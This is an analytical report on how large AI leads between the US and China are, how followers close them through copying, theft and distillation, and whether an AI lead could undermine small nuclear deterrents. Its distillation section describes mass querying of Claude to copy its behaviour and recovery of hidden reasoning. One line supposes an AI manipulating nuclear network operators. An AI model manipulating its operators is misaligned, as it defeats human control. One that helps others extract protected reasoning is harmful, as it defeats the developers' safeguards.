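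Cunningham and colleagues used the Anthropic survey to estimate how strong the loop is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In past data, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assumed that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or about 15 percent more effort for each point.

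They compared this with the progress of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A fourfold gain in productivity spread over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. To reach it, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

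This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold improvement. If we change only this assumption to Ho's figure, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, and Anthropic's 9 percent would exceed it. If we replace Anthropic's fourfold gain with the top of METR's range, the 9 percent falls to about 4 percent a point, which is below both thresholds. Tadepalli, using a different model, also found that the rate of efficiency progress was the main source of uncertainty. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train their models and how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

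An acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a piece of code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that use the same amount of computing power. If AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, the total only halves, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other. They expect growth spurts like this, and they think AI might become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work most of the economy depends on.

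The economic loop shows little sign so far of running at the scale of whole countries. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

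## What narrows a lead in AI

Most of the calculations in the previous section assumed that the leader and the follower work alone. But a follower can copy, buy or steal much of what the leader has learned, which usually costs less than rediscovering it. How much this narrows the lead depends on what the follower gets by each method, and none of them gives it the leader's chips.

### Published ideas and proof that something works

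The easiest thing to learn from a rival is that an approach works at all. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister did in 1954.

In September 2024, for example, OpenAI previewed o1, the first model to work through a problem in steps before answering, known as a reasoning model. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained o1. Davidson argues in his Forethought post that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as training o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

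DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on techniques that American companies had developed, so R1 was good evidence of how quickly a follower can reach a known target, but much weaker evidence that a follower can get ahead. Many people nevertheless concluded that China had caught up, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Followers have not always been as quick as DeepSeek. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, models that anyone can download took more than a year to match GPT-4.

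Followers also learn methods from papers and products. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers can save money by waiting, too. Leading companies pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks, which the sellers often offer far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream.

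Copying does not teach followers which details matter, so they still have to experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if copying gave them everything they needed. Even with perfect instructions, a follower would have to train its model, which might take three months. Leaders also read followers' papers, and an idea that helps both sides equally does not change the ratio between them.

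### Hiring and theft

People who change jobs take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. Ho thinks this movement helps richer companies at least as much as poorer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. That may be changing, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and more and more of them are staying there, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

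Theft could transfer the most capability at once, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model. The thief would still need chips to run it and researchers to build a better one. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows how often theft happens, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce it.

Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the first American bombs, but it still needed four years to build its own, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a follower can buy or rent some of them, which nobody could do with plutonium.

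### Open weights

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Most leading Chinese developers do this, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that openness helps China stay near the frontier with few chips, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

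Open weights therefore transfer little directly from American leaders to Chinese followers, but they matter more to everyone else. A country that has never trained a large model can download one that is only months behind the frontier and pay only for the chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Downloading a model does not give the country the ability to make the next one, and with few chips it can run only a few copies. But it can keep the model permanently, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights.

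### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to respond the same way.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, which showed both the power and the limits of the method. On hard problems from a school mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Ho tentatively infers that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that need wide knowledge. A developer also needs large-scale training by trial and error to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

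The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months, using a method ChinaTalk describes. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation therefore closes about half the lead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so closing half the lead is like giving the Chinese companies two doublings, or four times as many chips.

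The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that testers find. But if all three numbers were exactly right, hiring, publication and theft together would have no net effect, which is hard to believe. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than the institute's figure for distillation.

Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude models through more than 151 million messages in three months, although several leading Chinese developers dispute that they depend on distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of mass copying. Anthropic estimates that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own assessments of their defences, and Anthropic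 expects attackers to find ways around them.

The defences are weakest for programming. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action, even if the reasoning stays hidden, and can run the code to check whether it works. A follower can train on those actions. Programming is also the skill that matters most for the software loop, so the leader has the most trouble protecting the ability that would most extend its lead.

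### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method is generous to open models, because they count as having caught up if they beat the older leader in as few as 5 percent of random re-samplings of the test scores. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

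Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. The leading models took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on how the lag is measured.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly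 seven months earlier. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In October, Epoch AI estimated that a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

The estimated gap between the United States and China is a little longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributes such swings to a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new method and the others work out how. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. Based on DeepSeek's published results, it looked only about two months behind.

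The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems on one mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent, respectively. Two models that solve nearly every problem on a test will always have similar scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record, but a gap that small is compatible with a lag of many months.

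Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, led some observers to conclude that the gap had closed. It beat several leading American models on one widely used index and trailed only the two newest. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Hacking tests showed a larger gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American model reached step 28.5. Another test asked models to turn known flaws in the code behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none, so a state that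 wanted this ability could not have relied on K3, even though it was nearly as good on the general index.

The newest estimate is the least certain because it is a journalist's projection rather than a new measurement. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models' reasoning. Six to nine months is probably a fair range for released models. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for a while before releasing them.

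These figures compare each side's best model but leave out how much each side can do with it. If a follower's model matches the leader's from six months ago, but the follower has a sixteenth of the computing power, it can run only about a sixteenth as many copies unless its model is cheaper to run. Chinese models are often cheaper. AISI spent roughly $85 on one attempt at the network attack with an Anthropic model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far.

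### The same lag at different speeds

A given time lead means a larger capability ratio when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *T* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival. The table gives the ratio for three values of *L*.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
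| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 128 |

A follower four months behind has 70 percent of the leader's capability when capability doubles every eight months, but only 6 percent when it doubles every month. To stay at 70 percent with monthly doubling, the follower would have to be only two weeks behind. That is impossible if copying an advance requires a three-month training run, since the leader's capability would grow eightfold in that time.

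CAISI's results allow a similar rough conversion for real models. CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Another weakness of the published lags is that they look backwards. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. Nobody knows the forward-looking gap until the follower gets there. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a case where the two could differ. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51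 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. If progress has just sped up, the backward-looking gap will be smaller than the forward-looking one.

By late November the leading American model scored 65 on that index and the leading Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap had doubled from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so we can't tell how much of the increase is real.

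### Davidson's diffusion objection

Davidson doubts that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, mainly because technology spreads. Japan, and later China, grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that already existed. Countries that trail in AI can likewise learn from the leader by buying access to its AI systems and training on their outputs, or by buying its robots and taking them apart.

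He also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Most of the world's workers, factories and machines are abroad, so those companies would earn the most by selling AI that directs, for example, German workers in German factories. The factories would then build the new robots in Germany, which would build more there. The American government could ban such sales, but it would give up a great deal of revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors, and slow the leader's own economic loop.

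A leader would therefore have to block diffusion deliberately. Davidson thinks the United States as it is now would struggle to do so, because its companies compete with each other and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group that had seized power might try. Davidson thinks it is more likely that the United States and its allies would together restrict what authoritarian countries can get.

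One reader of his post replied that people copy at human speed. Suppose the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as today, and engineers elsewhere need six months to reverse-engineer a new product and manufacture their own version. By the time they finish, the leader has made 50 years of progress at today's rate, and the copy is obsolete. The reader added that leaks would stop too, because AI systems would hold the sensitive knowledge now held by employees.

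Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too. If their AI also worked 100 times as fast, they could copy the leader's product in about two days, and the leader would make only the equivalent of six months' progress in that time. If their AI sped up copying tenfold, copying would take 18 days, and the leader would make the equivalent of five years' progress. He accepts that spying would become harder, but thinks that sales and publications spread technology more than spying does.

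The disagreement is about how good the followers' AI would be relative to the leader's. A follower six months behind might have AI that is almost as useful or far worse, depending on how much progress has accelerated. If the leader's companies compete to sell access to their best systems, followers can use those systems too. If a single company or government controls the best system, it can refuse to let anyone use that system to build a copy.

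The reply is much stronger for software than for factories. If physical capital doubles only about once a year, as Davidson expects at first, a six-month lead makes the leader's stock 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be. The leader's software could be many times better by then. To turn that advantage into a permanent economic lead, the leader would have to build physical industry much faster than Davidson expects, before its software stopped improving and the followers' AI caught up. Critics think it could, and neither side has much evidence about how fast AI could build factories.

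### Chip export controls

The United States has concentrated on restricting the hardware that followers cannot copy. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines for printing chips, which no other company makes. Since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia may not sell its best chips to Chinese companies, but in January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top models. The Chinese government told companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

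The rules had a large gap because Chinese companies could legally rent the banned chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. By late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the US Department of Commerce had tightened the rules on renting to Chinese companies.

There is good evidence that export controls hold back Chinese chipmaking. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. The controls have done less to cut China off from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than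 a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits, and one smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips.

Enforcement seems to make a difference. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. Since the new rental rules, Reuters has reported that Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to chips, and Bloomberg has reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. These reports are the most direct sign so far that the controls slow Chinese developers, but they cover only a few weeks and mainly one company.

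If a 16-fold shortfall in computing power puts China roughly 13 months behind, as the Institute for Progress's figures suggest, each halving of its computing power adds a little over three months to the lag. Controls that kept China at a sixteenth of the American level, when it would otherwise have had a quarter, would add about six and a half months. Nobody knows how much computing power China would have had without them. American companies would probably have more chips under any rules because they have far more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

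The controls may also become less effective, because they give China a reason to replace foreign chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. By Tom's Hardware's figures, though, Huawei's next AI chip will do only about a twenty-fifth as many calculations per second as Nvidia's newest when running models. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is much less sure after that. He adds that companies with more chips can run more AI researchers. Their lead in capability could therefore grow even if their lead in chips did not.

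## Whether an AI lead could defeat a small nuclear force

Software alone cannot sink submarines, so a state with better AI models and more chips than its rival would first have to turn that lead into working sensors, missiles and interceptors. If it did, the share of a small nuclear force that survives a first strike, or gets through defences afterwards, could fall towards zero. A few dozen or a few hundred warheads would then no longer be enough to deter an attack.

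Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, believes an AI lead could be enough to defeat a small nuclear force by the mid-2030s. Fearon considers this unlikely even if one side has AGI and the other does not. They disagree mostly about how much of the attacker's problem can be solved by greater intelligence.

### What an attacker would have to do

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six requirements for a first strike that would leave the victim unable to retaliate. The attacker would have to meet all six at once.

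| Requirement | What has made it hard | What it depends on now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the victim launching on warning | Missiles in silos can leave before the attack lands | How far an attacker trusts untested methods |
| Find and destroy submarines | Seawater hides them | Physics, then the number of sensors |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide | Which side adapts faster |
| Destroy silos | Concrete protects them | Having enough accurate warheads |
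| Intercept whatever survives | Decoys, and the cost of interceptors | Physics, then cost and speed of building |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout would kill millions | Leaders' choices |

Pimpale says that all of these are physically possible, and that deterrence has survived because doing them at scale is too expensive. The last column suggests this is only partly true, since spending more would not make seawater transparent or change what a president is willing to risk.

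Doing well on one requirement can partly make up for falling short on another, which is a good reason to take seriously the idea that an AI lead could defeat a small nuclear force. In the earlier example of a state with 200 warheads, 80 percent of which would work, an attacker without missile defences would have to destroy more than 99.3 percent of the warheads to bring the expected number of arrivals below one. If its defences could stop nine in ten of the remaining warheads, destroying 94 percent would be enough.

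Even so, an average of one warhead getting through is a poor result for the attacker. If each warhead's chance were independent of the others', there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one got through. To be 95 percent sure that none did, an attacker with the same defences would have to destroy 99.7 percent of the force.

### Finding submarines and launchers

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines instead, but the ocean distorts sound and is getting noisier. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said AI could most plausibly help find them by combining faint evidence from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes, to detect patterns that human analysts would miss.

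Pimpale would add large networks of satellites. He acknowledges that these could reveal a submarine's position only from time to time, and that underwater drones would have to follow it. Drones cannot yet do this well without human control. Winter-Levy replies that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, some in waters that Russia or China defends, and that submarines can use decoys. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. Better software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up, so physical limits matter more for tracking submarines than for anything else on Pimpale's list.

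Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says that the Americans never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. But the Soviet navy was slow to respond, and a similar delay could leave a state with only one or two submarines at sea open to being disarmed.

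Physics makes searching easier on land. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and machine learning could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The Pentagon has used AI to pick out objects in drone footage since 2017, through Project Maven, but governments publish almost nothing about how well such systems would find nuclear launchers. Past wars suggest that mobile launchers are hard to find. After the 1991 Gulf War, a survey for the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, partly because decoys and ordinary trucks looked so similar. Sensors and decoys have both improved a great deal since then.

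Many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald, who suggests netting over roads and dummy vehicles, neither of which requires good AI. In Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the attacker avoids such countermeasures by striking without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons and most other weapons are in known places. Only a few submarines would then be hard to find. A defender could remove much of this advantage by keeping more launchers and submarines on patrol, but this would be more expensive and lead to more accidents.

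Fearon also draws on the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), in which Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND argues that no computer could solve the attacker's problem. The hard part is sensor fusion, which means combining reports from different sensors and working out which refer to the same object. Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar trucks, and an hour later another satellite photographs ten similar trucks in different places. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the two sets. A computer can quickly find the best match between two sets, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for three or more, and every decoy multiplies the possibilities.

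According to Fearon, Geist concludes that AI will certainly not solve the sensor fusion problems that a disarming strike involves. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Mathematical results about the difficulty of such problems usually concern the hardest cases, and ordinary tracking systems often find good approximate answers. But an approximate answer is much less useful to an attacker who must find every weapon, and a defender can use decoys to make the problem harder.

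Fearon adds that AI could not predict a choice that a commander makes by tossing a coin. Such random choices would protect a submarine's future route, but they would not help if a drone were already following it.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might also leave some weapons intact but keep the order to fire from reaching them. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, but expects AI to find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or slow the system.

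The defender could disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly, as Fearon recommends, and use AI to find and repair the same flaws. An intruder would also have to keep its access undetected for a long time, and could not test its methods on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war. Fearon grants that an AI able to brainwash the people who run the network could get around any of these precautions, but adds that we might then have bigger problems than nuclear deterrence.

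Even a successful attack on communications would prevent retaliation only temporarily. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the country, and the Perimeter system gave the Soviet Union another way to retaliate without its leaders. Hacking could therefore give an attacker time to destroy the weapons, but the attacker would still have to find them.

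### The price of intercepting the survivors

Missile defence would let an attacker make some mistakes, and Pimpale says it makes the scheme viable. So far it has been uneconomical, because a rival can build another missile for less than it costs to stop one. He gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense.

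Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about ten times, but lowering an interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile it targets, so neither side would have a cost advantage.

Pimpale's evidence for large savings includes the accounts of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by between a half and just over two thirds. For a tenfold cut, the cost of making and launching would also have to fall by 68 to 80 percent. Some of that cost is office work too, and the price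 of components includes design and testing. Pimpale mentions navigation devices that sell for over $100,000 and may contain parts worth a few thousand. A tenfold cut is therefore possible, but AI would have to reduce manufacturing costs as well as design costs.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, estimated that a national missile defence broadly matching President Trump's plans would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space making up 60 percent of the total. The CBO assumed 7,800 of these interceptors, which together could engage only ten targets at once (The War Zone, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). They would have to fly in low orbits, where drag from the atmosphere could bring them down within about five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

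By these figures, a defender needs 780 interceptors, costing about $72 billion over 20 years, for each missile it wants to be able to engage simultaneously. Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors. At the CBO's ratio, they could engage about 128 missiles simultaneously and would cost roughly $460 billion a year. A tenfold cut in cost would reduce this to $46 billion a year, which the United States could afford. But each extra missile a rival could launch simultaneously would still cost the defender about $7 billion over 20 years, far more than the missile would cost the rival.

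### Golden Dome

The American programme, Golden Dome, is much less ambitious for now than Pimpale's scheme. Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks from any country. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that earlier policy was to defend against rogue states and accidental launches, and to rely on nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China.

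In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced a narrower first goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will link existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a rogue state. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technologies such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could consist of the interceptors already in Alaska and a few additions.

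Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. His figure differs from the CBO's partly because they describe different systems. The Pentagon has disclosed little about its design and refused to brief the CBO, which therefore priced a notional system based on the president's order. Guetlein has said he will not pursue interceptors in space if they prove unaffordable. He announced in August that 12 companies had passed the first ground tests, but the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the competition after that stage. In September the Senate majority leader thought Congress was unlikely to approve the extra $18 billion Trump had requested for the programme, and the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, doubt that it is worth its cost.

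Even limited attacks would be hard to stop. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, and the shots were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one got through. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each, along with decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the two travel together, and the United States has not yet shown that it can tell them apart. An interceptor could avoid this problem by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning, but the engine burns for less than three minutes.

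Under current plans, the United States will not have a defence by the mid-2030s that could make up for a failed first strike on Russia or China. Pimpale's forecast depends on costs falling far enough and soon enough to change those plans.

### A sudden jump

Fearon expects a threatened state to answer each improvement in its rival's forces, as the superpowers did. This takes time, so the speed of progress matters. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the leader moves faster, it may be able to strike before the threatened state has repaired its defences. An intelligence explosion would leave that state almost no time to react.

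This argument is strongest for advances that need only software. A state that already collects satellite images and intercepted signals might suddenly learn much more from them without its rivals noticing. New satellites, interceptors and fleets of drones take years to build, and others can see them. A sudden jump could therefore help an attacker find weapons or break into networks, but it would not provide the missile defences to stop any weapons the attacker missed, so an attacker that acted at once would have to destroy nearly every weapon in the first strike.

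While the attacker built its defences, the victim would have time to respond. Pimpale estimates that this would take a state two to five years after it gained a sufficient lead. China built about 350 silos in roughly four years. It could send more submarines and launchers on patrol much sooner, although crews and maintenance would limit how many. Pimpale replies that the leader would adapt faster, and that each new silo might cost the victim more than the weapon that destroys it. That could be true of silos, but moving launchers more often or building decoys costs much less.

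A visible build-up also makes a surprise attack harder, and Pimpale considers that the most feasible kind of attack. A government that sees a rival launching tens of thousands of interceptors would probably disperse its forces. Pimpale says the attacker might be able to disguise the satellites' purpose, but that spies might expose the plan.

Institutions would slow the attacker too. Winter-Levy points out that armed forces take much longer to test a new system, rewrite their plans and train people than inventors take to produce it. These delays make it unlikely that a state could go from a laboratory breakthrough to a disarming strike within weeks, even if AI did all the research. They don't guarantee the defender's safety, though, since its own bureaucracy may be just as slow.

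### How sure a leader would have to be

Lalwani asks what would happen if someone told the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She doubts that he would simply believe it or launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it.

Fearon explains that such doubt would be reasonable because thousands of steps would have to work the first time and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is 37 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it is 90 percent. A real attack would have backups, so its chances would probably be better than these figures at the same reliability per step. But the figures show how much the result depends on tiny failure rates that nobody has measured, and a more intelligent system would have no better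 data on them.

Some parts of the operation can be tested, though. A state that followed every Chinese missile submarine for a year without losing one would have good evidence that it could track them. It would still not know how well its defences would cope with real decoys, and a rival could stage misleading missile tests to confuse any AI that learned from them.

The risk of failure a leader would accept also depends on what is at stake. In the auction model, a leader who would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as he would gain from a successful attack should accept no more than about a 1 percent risk of failure. Smaller, more accurate warheads might lower one political barrier to an attack, since Pimpale thinks they could reduce civilian deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. They would not protect the attacker's own cities if the strike failed.

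As in the Cold War, American strategists disagree about whether limiting the damage from a rival's retaliation is worth much if the rival's remaining weapons could still devastate the United States. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it isn't, but American policy has long assumed it is. AI could make limiting damage much easier without ever making a first strike safe, and whether that would embolden a president depends on his judgement.

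### Why a small arsenal is more exposed

A missile defence has a limited number of interceptors, so it stops a certain number of warheads rather than a fixed share of them. Suppose a first strike leaves 5 percent of a state's warheads, and the attacker's defences can stop 20. A state with 200 warheads would have 10 left, and none would arrive. A state with 1,000 would have 50 left, and 30 would arrive. In this simple case, the first 400 warheads provide no deterrent. Deterrence still rises with the size of the arsenal and then levels off, but it starts to rise at a much larger arsenal.

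According to WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*, the CBO sized its notional missile defense system for a full attack by a country such as North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, and expects that a full attack by a larger power would overwhelm it.

Small forces also have fewer hiding places, so an attacker is more likely to find every weapon. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each submarine, it would find all of four submarines 66 percent of the time and all of ten 35 percent of the time. But a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at once, so a state would gain more from having several kinds of launcher than from buying more submarines.

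Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike. Russia has little AI industry, but its thousands of warheads would be hard to destroy. Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have small arsenals and no strong AI industry. NATO gives Britain and France some protection, because an attacker might also have to deal with the American arsenal. North Korea, Fearon's main example of a secure small state, is probably among the most exposed.

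Fearon replies that a state can stop relying on missiles. Russia has a nuclear-powered torpedo, and he suggests that others could hide weapons on the seabed or inside a rival's territory. A fairly weak state could use such methods, which supports his view that no power could be sure of escaping retaliation. But these methods would make the world more dangerous. A hidden weapon deters only if the rival suspects that it exists, and the rival would then have a strong reason to hunt for it. The owner would also find it harder to protect the weapon from theft or accident.

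### Fear of a first strike

A government that wrongly believes its weapons are vulnerable may act much as if they were. The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines strategic stability as a situation in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Fear of a first strike can create both incentives.

Suppose a leader expects 100 million of his people to die if the rival strikes first, but only 20 million if his own side does. If he cares only about minimizing those deaths, he should strike once he thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 20 percent. If he comes to believe that AI would reduce the deaths from striking first to 5 million, the threshold falls to 5 percent. The rival can do the same calculation and may decide to strike first. War could therefore start even if neither side wants it and the estimate of 5 million is wrong.

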